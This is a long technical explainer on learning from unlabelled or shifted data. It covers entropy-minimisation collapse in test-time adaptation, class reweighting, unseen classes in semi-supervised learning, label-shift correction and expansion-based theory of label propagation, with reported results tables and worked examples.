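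Networks can also lower entropy by enlarging their scores. Doubling a score raises confidence from 90% to 98.8% without changing the label. Press and colleagues argue that this is uncommon in test-time adaptation because the final layer stays fixed. But Chen and colleagues updated only the normalisation layers and still measured rapid growth in Tent's scores on snowy ImageNet images. Scores can grow with a fixed final layer because a larger γ can enlarge the features that feed into it. Chen and colleagues measured only one network and one corruption, so how often this happens is still unknown.

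These accounts mostly explain different things. The trivial solution explains why collapse is possible, and the tilt helps explain which shifts lead to it and which class the model collapses to. Cluster refinement explains the early gains, and the later drift explains how accuracy can fall without every prediction becoming the same.

The explanations differ on the root cause of collapse. Nielen and colleagues attribute it to prediction bias. They tested an earlier suggestion that a few examples with very large gradients destabilise the network because they change it too much in a single update. Adapting only on examples from different parts of the range of gradient sizes made essentially no difference, either where adaptation worked or where it collapsed. They also found that counteracting the bias prevented collapse.

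ZeroSiam prevents collapse without measuring class shares. It inserts a small linear layer before the final one and compares predictions made with and without the added layer. Training lowers the entropy of the prediction made with the layer but penalises any difference between the two predictions, which discourages easy ways to lower entropy, such as favouring one class for every image. On corrupted ImageNet images in random order, ZeroSiam averaged 50.1% accuracy across the five networks, compared with 33.5% for Tent. Two different remedies work, so the success of either is weak evidence about which cause came first.

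### Giving each predicted class equal weight

The remedy from Nielen and colleagues, called Distribution Shift Bias Reduction, reduces the influence of classes that the network predicts often. It multiplies each example's entropy by

1 / (K × share of the example's predicted class)

where K is the number of classes. In the 85-to-15 example, each patch labelled normal gets a weight of 0.59 and each one labelled tumour gets 3.33. Both groups then have a total weight of 50, their pushes cancel, and b stays at zero.

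When there are many classes, a single batch may contain only a few of them, so the method keeps a running average of the predicted shares. By default, each update combines 90% of the previous average with 10% of the new batch's shares. *DELTA* (2023) had already proposed weighting by predicted class frequency to stop dominant classes from controlling adaptation. The newer work adds the explanation based on merging features and the medical tests.

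In those tests, the labelled data came from one or more hospitals, organs or collections (the source). The researchers adapted each network on unlabelled data from another (the target) and tested it on held-out data from the target. The table gives balanced accuracy for ResNet, a standard image network, averaged over all pairings of source and target.

| Data | No adaptation | Tent | Equal weighting |
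|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon, five hospitals | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Histopantum, tumours in four organs | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| MammoBench, mammograms | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| GliomaMRI, brain scans | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

Tent's accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the Camelyon hospital pairs, which its average doesn't show. Equal weighting collapsed on none of them. Camelyon accounts for more than half of the method's average gain of 4.2 points. The average gain was 2.6 points with a vision transformer, another type of network.

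### When the skew is real

The weights depend only on predictions, so they are the same whether predicting 85% "normal" is a mistake or matches the true proportion. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) identifies another cause of skew, a network's bias towards classes common in the source data. Telling these causes apart requires estimating the target's class proportions, which needs further assumptions.

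Equal weighting does not force the network to predict the classes equally often. If the split of 85 to 15 is correct and the clusters are well separated, the weights protect the minority, which plain entropy minimisation would merge into the majority. However, they also magnify mistakes about a rare class. Suppose a screening hospital has 10 tumour patches in 1,000, and the network finds all 10 but also labels 20 normal patches as tumour. Each patch labelled tumour now carries about 32 times the weight of one labelled normal. The 20 false alarms make up 2% of the patches but a third of the total weight, and they can draw similar normal patches towards the tumour side.

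Nielen and colleagues partially tested this by feeding the network corrupted ImageNet images sorted by class, so each batch contained mostly one class even though the full set was balanced. The vision transformer's accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Usual order | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| Equal weighting, 90% of old average kept | 64.4% | 42.2% |
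| Equal weighting, 99% kept | 64.9% | 56.2% |
| ROID | 64.6% | 86.4% |

With the default setting, the method went from 12.5 points ahead of Tent to 10.8 points behind. Keeping 99% of the old average, which spreads the estimate over roughly 100 batches instead of 10, restored a small lead. The longer average works here because the classes balance out over time, so it would not help at a hospital where tumours stay rare.

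ROID, the method from *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023), also reduces bias during adaptation, but then uses the same skew in the opposite way, adjusting its final predictions towards the classes that seem common in the current batch. If most images in a batch look like geysers, ROID becomes more likely to label an uncertain one a geyser too. The rest of the batch is strong evidence when images really do arrive in groups, but it is misleading when fog has caused the geyser predictions. On the same sorted images, ROID's accuracy with ResNet was 2.7%, compared with 31.4% for the unadapted network.

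Accuracy can collapse on unbalanced data even without entropy minimisation. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports tests on batches from a single ImageNet class. Even on clean images, Tent reduced accuracy by 70 points from an initial 70.8%, and recomputing the normalisation statistics without minimising entropy also reduced it by 70 points. Subtracting a batch's average removes what its images have in common, which here includes features that identify their class. This cannot explain the collapses that Nielen and colleagues saw, because their ResNet normalises each image separately.

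### What the feature plots can show

The evidence that clusters merge includes coloured maps of the features before and during adaptation. Nielen and colleagues made them with t-SNE and UMAP, two methods for drawing high-dimensional points on a flat page. Both are designed to keep close neighbours together, but neither can preserve every distance. For example, four points can all be the same distance from one another in three dimensions, but not on a page. Two groups that touch in the drawing may therefore be separate in the full feature space, and groups that look well separated may be closer than they appear.

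The coloured regions behind the points come from a vote among the predicted classes of neighbouring points in the two-dimensional plot, so they are not the network's real decision regions either. The maps show which examples the network labels normal and how those labels spread during adaptation. They cannot show whether tumour features have overlapped with normal ones or have only crossed the decision boundary.

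The paper also measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch gets a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen normal one. It doesn't depend on where the cut-off lies. On Camelyon, ROC-AUC averaged 97.0% for ResNet before adaptation and 98.8% after equal weighting, while balanced accuracy rose from 87.4% to 96.5%. The unadapted networks already ranked most patches correctly, which suggests that many of their errors came from a misplaced boundary rather than from classes that had become inseparable. Tent lowered ROC-AUC to 93.9%, even though it slightly raised balanced accuracy.

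These are averages over 20 hospital pairs, and the classes may still overlap in the worst pairs. One could check a particular pair by freezing the network before adaptation and training a new final layer on labelled target features. If the new layer separated held-out tumour patches from normal ones, the clusters had crossed the old boundary without merging.

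## Unlabelled data with other classes or other class proportions

In the examples so far, every unlabelled input belonged to one of the labelled classes. Real archives may contain other classes too. For example, a hospital's labelled lymph node slides may show only normal tissue and breast cancer, while its unlabelled slides include granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells that infections can cause. An archive may also contain the same classes as the labelled slides but in very different proportions.

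### A cluster with no correct label

An unseen class is one with no labelled examples. A standard classifier's probabilities for the known classes add up to 100%, so it cannot output "none of these". If the known classes are normal and tumour, pseudo-labelling gives each granuloma one of those two labels, and entropy minimisation raises the probability of whichever class the model already rates as more likely.

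The two-cluster example shows the damage. This time the labelled and test data have the same distribution, with class 0 centred at −1 and class 1 at 1. The unlabelled data contain both clusters plus an unseen class of the same size, centred at 5. The boundary starts at 0, and the learner again moves it to the midpoint between the means of the two pseudo-classes.

| Round | Mean of pseudo-class 0 | Mean of pseudo-class 1 | New boundary | Test error |
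|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | −0.42 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |

The model labels the unseen class "class 1", which shifts the mean of that pseudo-class to the right. The boundary moves right too, first cutting class 1 in half and then passing it entirely, so the model ends up merging the two classes it was supposed to separate. The final boundary runs through the widest gap in the unlabelled data, so checking for low-density separation does not reveal the error. A confidence threshold does not help if confidence grows with distance from the boundary, because the unseen class is further from the boundary than any real example of class 1.

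In this example, if the unseen cluster is less than a third the size of each known cluster, the boundary stays in the gap between the known classes and the error remains zero. Only this ratio matters, so deleting unlabelled examples of the known classes does the same damage as adding examples of the unseen class.

### Animals and vehicles

Much of the concern about unseen classes goes back to an experiment by Oliver and colleagues, in which adding unlabelled images could make a classifier worse. The classifier had to distinguish six animals, with 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes. At one extreme, all four were among the six animals, and at the other, all four were vehicles.

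Oliver and colleagues concluded that it may be better to pay for more labels than to collect unlabelled data largely unrelated to the task. They also noted that they had not retuned the methods for the mismatched data, and that retuning might narrow the gap.

### Adding images without taking others away

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object that when such experiments fix the size of the unlabelled set, each unseen-class image they add replaces a known-class one. Accuracy may then fall because the model has lost useful examples rather than because the unseen-class images are harmful.

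Losing useful examples does lower accuracy. Removing all the unlabelled images of known classes, while keeping the number of unseen-class images fixed, reduced FlexMatch's accuracy from 75.6% to 62.6%. FlexMatch is a version of FixMatch with a separate, adjustable threshold for each class.

Their main experiment therefore kept the number of known-class images constant. They trained on 100 labelled images and a fixed set of unlabelled images from five known CIFAR-10 classes, and added between zero and 25,000 unlabelled images from the five unseen classes. They ran a similar test on CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes, 50 unseen classes and 1,000 labels. In both tests, only the unlabelled data changed, and the test images came from the known classes. The table gives average accuracy over three runs, with no unseen-class images and with all 25,000.

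| Method | CIFAR-10, none → all | CIFAR-100, none → all |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7% → 65.4% | 42.1% → 41.3% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% → 36.5% | 44.1% → 17.6% |
| FlexMatch | 77.0% → 63.8% | 44.3% → 31.7% |
| UDA | 64.5% → 55.2% | 38.0% → 39.6% |

He et al. conclude that unseen classes do not necessarily harm semi-supervised learning and can sometimes improve it. On CIFAR-100, unseen classes did make UDA, a form of consistency regularisation, more accurate, but it remained less accurate than the network trained only on the labelled images.

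The objection holds for the slope, meaning how much of a fall in accuracy to attribute to each added image, but it does not undermine a comparison with the labels-only network. Removing known-class images can at worst remove their benefit, which would leave a method level with that network. If a method does worse, something about training on the remaining images must be harmful. When all of the unlabelled images in the animal experiment were vehicles, any accuracy below that of the labels-only network must therefore have come from training on the vehicle images.

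The intermediate results of that experiment are harder to interpret because the unlabelled images covered only four of the six labelled animals. Their class proportions were therefore wrong even when they included no vehicles, a problem that He and colleagues do not raise.

The new experiments also show plenty of harm. With all the unseen-class images added, six of the 15 methods tested on CIFAR-10 and all 14 tested on CIFAR-100 did worse than the labels-only network. On CIFAR-100, however, several trailed by only about a point, and six were already behind before any unseen-class images were added. He et al. themselves call the fixed-size design practical, because people usually collect a set of a given size without knowing how much of it is irrelevant.

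FixMatch was no better than the labels-only network when the unlabelled data contained no unseen classes, even though the labelled and unlabelled data then matched. Adding 5,000 images of trucks raised its accuracy from 61.2% to 71.0%, while adding 5,000 images of frogs lowered it to 50.4%. It is unclear how much of this is chance, because the standard deviations reported for the main CIFAR-10 test don't cover FixMatch.

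FlexMatch gives a more orderly picture of which unseen classes do damage:

| Unlabelled images added | FlexMatch accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.0% |
| 5,000 from all five unseen CIFAR-10 classes | 71.7% |
| 5,000 from a single unseen CIFAR-10 class | 64.0–68.2% |
| Images of a single handwritten digit | 58.6–61.9% |

The same number of images did more harm when they all came from one class, and images of digits, which look nothing like the known classes, did the most harm. Both results fit the interval example, where a compact, distant cluster pulls the boundary furthest. But He et al. did not examine the networks' features, so they did not test this explanation.

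### Methods that try to resist unseen classes

A method can remove the unlabelled examples that seem to come from other classes. It can also keep every example and give the doubtful ones less weight, as Guo and colleagues describe. Either approach could work in the interval example without being perfect. If a detector removed 80% of the unseen class and 10% of each known class, the unseen cluster would shrink to 22% of the size of a known one, below the critical third. If it removed the same 80% but also half of each known class, the ratio would be 40% and the boundary would still drift away.

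Guo and colleagues point out that a good detector of unknown classes usually needs many labelled examples of the known ones. But semi-supervised learning is meant for cases where labelled examples are scarce. If cats are a known class and dogs are not, an unusual cat may look as unfamiliar as a dog when there are only 20 labelled images per class.

He and colleagues included five methods designed for this problem. OpenMatch adds a separate yes-or-no classifier for each known class, so an image can get a "no" for every class. Fix-A-Step leaves the unlabelled images out of an update when they would push the network in a direction that conflicts with the labelled ones. UASD trains on the average of the network's past predictions and uses confidence to identify outliers. MTCF learns an outlier score for each image while it learns to classify. CAFA scores whether images belong to shared classes,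 then applies domain adaptation.

| Method | CIFAR-10, none → all | CIFAR-100, none → all |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7% | 42.2% |
| OpenMatch | 71.3% → 47.3% | 36.7% → 29.2% |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2% → 50.9% | 44.8% → 24.1% |
| MTCF | 77.2% → 69.2% | 24.8% → 22.2% |
| CAFA | 65.2% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 41.2% |
| UASD | 61.8% → 61.8% | 41.5% → 41.1% |

OpenMatch builds on FixMatch and lost almost as much accuracy on CIFAR-10, 24.0 points compared with FixMatch's 24.7. Plain pseudo-labelling, which has no special defence, lost 2.3 points. UASD lost none, but it was no better than the labels-only network even when all the unlabelled images came from known classes. MTCF was the most useful of the five on CIFAR-10 but by far the worst on CIFAR-100.

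Adding images of a single handwritten digit to the unlabelled data lowered OpenMatch's accuracy from 71.3% to between 55.9% and 62.9%, depending on the digit, and MTCF's from 77.2% to between 57.3% and 63.2%. These methods can therefore fail even when the unseen class should be easy for a person to recognise, as digits are among photographs of animals and vehicles.

He and colleagues also used the letter data set, but they added letters from unseen classes, whereas Jia and colleagues added atypical examples of known letters. MTCF fell from 70.6% to 51.2%, the largest drop of any method, while pseudo-labelling fell from 71.9% to 71.4%. A hospital choosing a method would do better to compare it with a labels-only model on its own data than to rely on a paper's description of the method as "robust".

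Guo and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to use the examples of unseen classes for self-supervised learning. The network then learns useful features from the images without any class labels, so it does not have to force them into known classes. Transfer experiments by Oliver and colleagues offer some indirect support. The researchers trained a network on labelled ImageNet photographs after removing 252 classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10, then trained it further on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Its error rate was 12.9%, about the same as the 13.1% that their best semi-supervised method reached with unlabelled images of the CIFAR-10 classes. A network can evidently learn a lot from photographs of unrelated things when it does not have to mislabel them. However, ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10, and its labels may account for much of the benefit.

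Open-world methods create new classes for examples from unseen classes. He and colleagues tested two, ORCA and SORL, and report that adding unseen-class images improved the classification of both known and unseen classes. The test data in that experiment included the unseen classes, so the task differed from the one in the tables.

### The right classes in the wrong proportions

Under label shift, every unlabelled example belongs to a known class, but pseudo-labelling can still go wrong. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of normal and tumour patches correctly classifies 90% of each. It then labels 1,000 patches from a hospital where 90% of patches are normal.

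| True class | Pseudo-label "normal" | Pseudo-label "tumour" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (900) | 810 | 90 |
| Tumour (100) | 10 | 90 |

The classifier is still right 90% of the time, but half of its tumour labels are now wrong, compared with 10% on balanced data. It labels 18% of the patches as tumour when the true share is 10%, and a model retrained on these labels would learn the inflated share.

Raising the confidence threshold helps less than one might expect. If the classes are balanced and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, 95% of the patches to which it gives a 95% chance of tumour are tumour. At this hospital, only 68% of them are.

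If how each class looks has not changed, the correct proportions can be recovered without any new labels:

1. Use held-out labelled patches to measure how often the classifier answers "tumour" for each class. Here the rates are 90% for tumour patches and 10% for normal ones.
2. Find the tumour share t that would produce the observed 18% of tumour predictions. Solving 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.18 gives t = 10%.
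3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by that class's new share divided by its old one, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The multipliers are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for tumour and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for normal.

A patch that originally had an 80% chance of tumour now has a 31% chance, so its label changes to normal. The corrected classifier predicts tumour only where the original probability was above 90%.

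If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, this correction reduces the errors from 100 to about 48 and the share of tumour labels that are wrong from 50% to 18%, but it raises the number of missed tumours from 10 to about 34. The correction may therefore be worse for a hospital that cares most about finding cancer, even if it produces better pseudo-labels.

### Estimating the new proportions

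With more than two classes, step 2 becomes a matrix equation. Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture*, give the estimate of the multipliers as

w = C⁻¹q

where C records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the source, and q contains the shares of the predicted classes in the target. The estimate becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. If it were right about only 60% of each class, the share of tumour predictions would be 0.4 + 0.2t, so an error of one percentage point in that share would become an error of five points in t.

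The RLLS method therefore pulls the estimate towards no change. MLLS finds the class proportions that best explain the classifier's probabilities on the unlabelled data, which requires those probabilities to be accurate. All these methods also assume that the shift is label shift, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

Most earlier methods, according to Fan and colleagues, used the unlabelled data only to estimate the multipliers, and then trained on the reweighted labelled examples. Fan and colleagues train on both. They show that the average loss on a plain mixture of source and target data can differ from the loss on the target by at most

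2βC × (distance between the two sets of class proportions)

Here β is the weight of the source in the mixture, and C is now the largest possible loss. The distance is the total variation distance, which is 0.4 between a 50:50 class split and a 90:10 one. Reweighting the source to match the target's class proportions reduces both this distance and the difference in loss to zero.

They also claim that under label shift no classifier can be perfect on both the plain mixture and the target. This is too strong, because if each class occupies its own interval, a cut-off between the intervals is perfect whatever the proportions. Their proof applies Bayes' theorem but leaves out the ratio of the class proportions. The practical point still holds for classes that overlap, as the normal and tumour scores do.

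### How much correction helps

*Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (Pham, Herrmann and Zabih, 2025) tested correction under a severe shift in class proportions. The labelled CIFAR-10 set had 500 images in its most common class and about three in its rarest. The unlabelled set had 4,000 in its most common class and about 27 in its rarest. In one case, the classes had the same order of frequency in both sets. In the other, the order was reversed, so the rarest labelled class was the most common unlabelled one. The test set was balanced, so its class proportions differed from those of the labelled and unlabelled data in both cases. In the reversed case, all three sets had different proportions.

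| Method | Same order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.2% | 63.1% |
| FixMatch | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| SimPro | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| SimPro+ | 77.8% | 83.3% |

FixMatch does not correct for differences in class proportions between the labelled and unlabelled data, and it did worse than training on the labelled data alone when the unlabelled proportions were the reverse of the labelled ones. SimPro alternates between estimating the unlabelled proportions and retraining on pseudo-labels adjusted to match them. It did better when the proportions were reversed than when they matched, perhaps because the unlabelled images then included many examples of the classes with few labels.

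SimPro's lead over FixMatch comes partly from better pseudo-labels and partly from adjusting its predictions for a balanced test set. Pham and colleagues assume that the test set is balanced, but a hospital would rarely know the class proportions it will encounter in use.

The paper's own version, SimPro+, estimates the class proportions in a separate first stage. It averages the model's predictions over all the data, then corrects the average using the model's mistakes on the labelled examples, giving more weight to classes that are less likely to be labelled. The estimate is "doubly robust" because it is unbiased if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are right.

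They measured the estimates by total variation distance from the true proportions. In the reversed case, assuming unchanged proportions would give a distance of about 0.88. RLLS, applied to a network trained only on the labelled images, reduced this only to 0.77, and MLLS to 0.43. The labelled set had only three examples of what had become the most common class, which makes such a network's mistakes hard to measure. SimPro's usual estimate already had a distance of 0.040, which left almost no room for improvement, and the doubly robust estimate had one of 0.039. When the labelled and unlabelled orders matched, the doubly robust estimate reduced the distance from 0.071 to 0.017, and accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

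SimPro+ beat SimPro in nine of ten CIFAR-10 settings, but usually by less than a point, so most of the benefit comes from making a reasonable correction rather than from the choice of estimator. On CIFAR-100, where the most common class had only 50 labels, even the best estimate in the severe reversed case had a distance of 0.32. Even with such rough estimates, SimPro and SimPro+ both reached about 45% in that case, compared with 32.5% for labels only.

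SimPro reached 93.3% accuracy when the unlabelled classes were equally common, but this result is hard to compare with the others because that set had about 40,000 images, while the skewed sets had about 9,300. The higher accuracy could come from the better balance, the larger number of images or both. In the older experiments, the effects of unseen classes and missing known-class images were similarly hard to separate.

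These corrections also assume that the unlabelled data contains no unseen classes. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 1,000 patches are granulomas, and the classifier labels all of them tumour. Of the other 800, 90% are normal, as before. The classifier now makes 344 tumour predictions, and step 2 gives a tumour share of 30.5%, when the true share is 8%. Adjusting the pseudo-labels to this estimate would leave far too many normal patches labelled as tumour. Filtering out the unseen class first would help, but a filter that also discarded unusual tumours would make the estimate too low.

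## When labels do carry over to shifted data

Unlabelled target data can be enough when each target cluster lies close to the source cluster with the same label, or when a change to the inputs that preserves their labels connects the two. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* that a learner can then reach a low target error even if the model supplying its labels is wrong about every target input. Their proof depends on expansion, the property that the neighbours of any small part of a cluster cover a larger part of it.

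### Expansion with and without a gap

Start with a set of alterations that should not change an input's label, such as a slight change in stain colour. Two inputs are neighbours if some altered copy of one is also an altered copy of the other. Write N(V) for all the neighbours of the points in V. In the definition from Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, a distribution P has (a, c)-expansion, with c above 1, if every set V with P(V) ≤ a satisfies

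P(N(V)) ≥ min(c · P(V), 1)

Suppose a cluster of brightness readings has a source part from 0 to 1 and a target part from 1 to 2, each with half the data. If an alteration can change a reading by up to 0.25, readings within 0.5 of each other are neighbours. The source part's neighbours reach up to 1.5 and contain 75% of the cluster's data, 1.5 times the source part's share. No other set with at most half the data grows by a smaller factor, so the cluster has (½, 1.5)-expansion. Moving the target part away from the source part reduces the expansion factor c, which is 1.5 here.

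| Target part | Gap | Share of the cluster reached from the source part | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | None | 75% | 1.5 |
| 1.3 to 2.3 | 0.3 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1.6 to 2.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 1, so no expansion |

A cluster can therefore have a visible gap and still expand. If the gap exceeds 0.5, a classifier can label the two parts differently while giving each reading the same label as its altered copies. Other alterations could still connect the parts. For example, if they included adding 1.6 to a reading, every source reading would have a neighbour in the target part.

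Expansion is a property of the whole distribution, so it can hold even when the points in a training set are far apart. Wei and colleagues give an example of bell-shaped classes in many dimensions that have (½, 1.5)-expansion, although two sampled points are almost never neighbours. A graph built from such a sample would have almost no edges along which to propagate labels. Expansion might still help a neural network, because training the network to predict consistently around the training examples can also make it consistent around unseen ones.

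### Paired clusters and a teacher

Cai and colleagues consider the adaptation setting and divide the data into pairs, each with a source part and a target part. All of a pair has one true class, and different pairs do not overlap. A class can own many pairs, so poodles in the source might be paired with Labradors in the target. The guarantee uses four numbers:

- c is the expansion of each pair, counting its source and target parts equally.
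- γ is the teacher's margin. The teacher is a classifier trained on source labels, and on every source part it must choose the true class more often than any other class, by at least γ. With two classes, a teacher that is right 75% of the time on each part has a margin of 0.5.
- r is the largest ratio between a pair's share of the target and its share of the source. If a tumour type makes up 10% of the source and 20% of the target, r is at least 2.
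- μ is an upper limit on how often the true labels are inconsistent. An input counts as inconsistent if any allowed alteration would change its true class, and μ limits the share of such inputs in an equal mixture of source and target data.

Among the classifiers that are inconsistent on at most a fraction μ of the same mixture, the learner picks the one that agrees most often with the teacher on the source. It does not use the teacher's predictions on the target, so it can get information about target labels only through consistency.

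The label spreads as follows:

1. Call an input stable if the classifier gives the same answer to all its altered copies. Two stable neighbours must have the same answer, because they have an altered copy in common.
2. Suppose the stable inputs in a pair have two different answers, and let V be those with the less common one. Every neighbour of V outside V must be unstable. If c is 1.5, these neighbours make up at least half as much data as V. Unstable inputs make up at most μ of the data, so in the simplest case, with two classes and equal pair shares in both domains, the inputs in all such sets V make up at most 2μ.
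3. Nearly all of each pair therefore gets a single answer. Giving a whole pair the wrong class would reduce agreement with the teacher on its source part by at least γ. The true labelling is among the classifiers the learner considers, and the learner's choice must agree with the teacher at least as often as the truth does. It can therefore get only a few pairs wrong.
4. A pair's target share is at most r times its source share, which turns the limit on wrong source pairs into a limit on target error.

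The full proof, which allows more classes and unequal shares, gives

target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ

With c = 1.5, r = 2, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.001, the bound is 5 × 8 × 2 × 0.001/0.5, or 16%. With μ = 0.01 it is 160%, which guarantees nothing. The 0.3 gap in the example reduces c to 1.2, which raises the bound from 16% to 35% when μ = 0.001. For the same μ, the bound falls to 9.6% at c = 2 and does not improve for larger c.

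The bound approaches zero with μ, however inaccurate the teacher is, as long as its margin stays positive. But the learner's classifier must also satisfy the limit μ, and an input counts as inconsistent if even one alteration changes the classifier's answer. Ordinary networks often fail such worst-case tests. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves related bounds for classifiers that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, but these bounds require a stronger form of expansion that does not depend on a few rare links.

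Cai and colleagues also extend their theorem to source and target parts connected only through other unlabelled data. In the example with a gap of 0.6, unlabelled readings spread evenly from 0 to 2.6 would restore expansion, with c at about 1.38. Unlike gradual self-training, this does not require the intermediate data to be in order.

### Starting from pseudo-labels on the target

The earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues concerns a learner that fits pseudo-labels on the target while staying consistent. It requires fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class to be wrong and c to be above 3. In that case

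target error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If 10% of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong, c is 6 and μ is 0.001, the bound is 4.2%, so consistency corrects more than half of the mistakes. The bound doesn't fall to zero as μ does, because it also depends on the errors in the pseudo-labels.

In the two-cluster example, a shift of 1 gives half of class 0 the wrong pseudo-label, so this theorem does not apply, even though one way of refitting the boundary corrected every mistake. The theorem also assumes expansion over whole classes, which a rare tumour type separate from all the others can violate because it has no neighbours outside itself. Cai and colleagues avoid both problems by using the teacher only on the source and requiring expansion only within pairs, but they must assume that every target part belongs to a pair with the right label.

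Wei and colleagues also tested consistency in domain adaptation, using labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They penalised networks whose predictions changed under tiny, deliberately chosen alterations. The table gives target accuracy for four of their six tests.

| Source → target | Source only | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels and consistency | Entropy minimisation and consistency |
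|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → house numbers | 35.8% | 38.3% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Handwritten digits → digits on coloured backgrounds | 57.3% | 60.7% | 81.4% | 28.9% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 77.8% | 85.7% | 93.0% | 42.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.7% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 67.6% |

Consistency raised accuracy by over 20 points on the digits with coloured backgrounds, even though the source classifier mislabelled 43% of them. At least one class must therefore have had an error rate above the theorem's limit of a third, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Without pseudo-labels, consistency and entropy minimisation did worse than the source classifier in five of the six tests. A network can be confident and consistent about a cluster while giving it the wrong label. These results are mostly from single runs. They are also the best accuracies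 reached on labelled target images during training, so someone without target labels should expect lower accuracy.

### Where the pairing comes from

The pairs in the theorem by Cai and colleagues assume label correspondence. The earlier example, with source clusters at −1 and 1 and target clusters at 1 and 3, shows how restrictive this assumption is. The theorem excludes world A, where the target's class 0 occupies the same place as the source's class 1, because different pairs cannot overlap. It also excludes worlds B and C if the only alterations allowed are small changes in brightness, because the cluster at 3 is then too far from any source cluster.

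A stronger alteration can connect the cluster at 3 to a labeled cluster, but the choice of alteration determines which label it gets. Mirroring every reading around 1 turns 3 into −1, so a consistent classifier assigns the cluster to class 0. Mirroring around 2 turns 3 into 1, so the cluster goes to class 1. The first choice is right in world B and the second in world C, and each mislabels half of the target in the other world. In either case, the classifier fits the source perfectly and gives every reading the same label as its mirror image, so the observed data can't reveal the mistake.

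Mirroring brightness readings would be arbitrary without a specific reason. Changing the colours of tissue images is better justified because it relies on outside knowledge, and that knowledge allows labels from one hospital to be used at another.

### Attempts to measure expansion

Even when the pairing is right, expansion is hard to check. The definition covers every small subset of a cluster, and Lang and colleagues note that checking all subsets is coNP-complete, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Sorting real data into clusters that each have one true label also requires knowing those labels.

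Wei and colleagues tested the assumption on images of ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks, generated by a model called BigGAN. A classifier was wrong on about 6.3% of them. Starting from 200 images per class, they searched BigGAN's possible outputs for similar images that the classifier got wrong, and found one within a chosen distance for 20% of the starting images. Images within that distance of a mistake therefore made up about 3.2 times as much of the data as the mistakes themselves. That is just above the theorem's threshold of 3, but the ratio depends on the distance they chose, and they measured it for only one set of images. The test also involved no distribution shift, because all the images came from the same generator.

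Lang and colleagues tested a related kind of expansion on film reviews from IMDb, treating paraphrases as neighbours. A crude rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and left the rest unlabelled. They trained simple classifiers on these labels, using features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The training reviews and the unlabelled ones came from the same collection but differed in their use of the two words.

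| Reviews | Error of the rule | Error of the classifier | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with a rule label | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Positive, with a rule label | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Negative, no rule label | – | 16% | 37% |
| Positive, no rule label | – | 29% | 33% |

For reviews with a rule label, the bound correctly suggested that training would correct the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but might not on positive ones. However, Lang and colleagues needed the true labels to find the rule's mistakes and calculate the bound. They also searched for the worst expansion by retraining on different samples, which could miss a worse case.

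More recent studies measure other properties of real features. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) scores how well features connect images of the same class across domains, where lower is better. Pretrained features scored 0.54, 0.46 and 0.63 on three image collections, compared with 1.37, 1.78 and 3.31 for ordinary training on the source. These scores suggest that pretraining brings clusters of the same class closer together, but not that a label could spread through all of each cluster. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) found lower accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images when the class averages had moved further in feature space, which is even less direct evidence about whether labels can spread. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) still relies on Wei and colleagues for the claim that expansion is realistic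 for images.

### New subclasses of familiar classes

Cai and colleagues tested their approach on Entity-30, a BREEDS benchmark task that involves sorting photographs into 30 broad classes. The labelled source and unlabelled target contain different subclasses of each class, as if a network learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. The test images came from the target, so this is the adaptation setting.

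"A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift" compares FixMatch with DANN and MDD, which try to make source and target features look alike. All the networks started from features learned by SwAV, which clusters images without labels and trains a network to put altered copies of an image in the same cluster.

| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 91.9% | 56.7% |
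| DANN | 92.8% | 61.0% |
| MDD | 92.7% | 64.0% |
| FixMatch | 90.9% | 72.6% |

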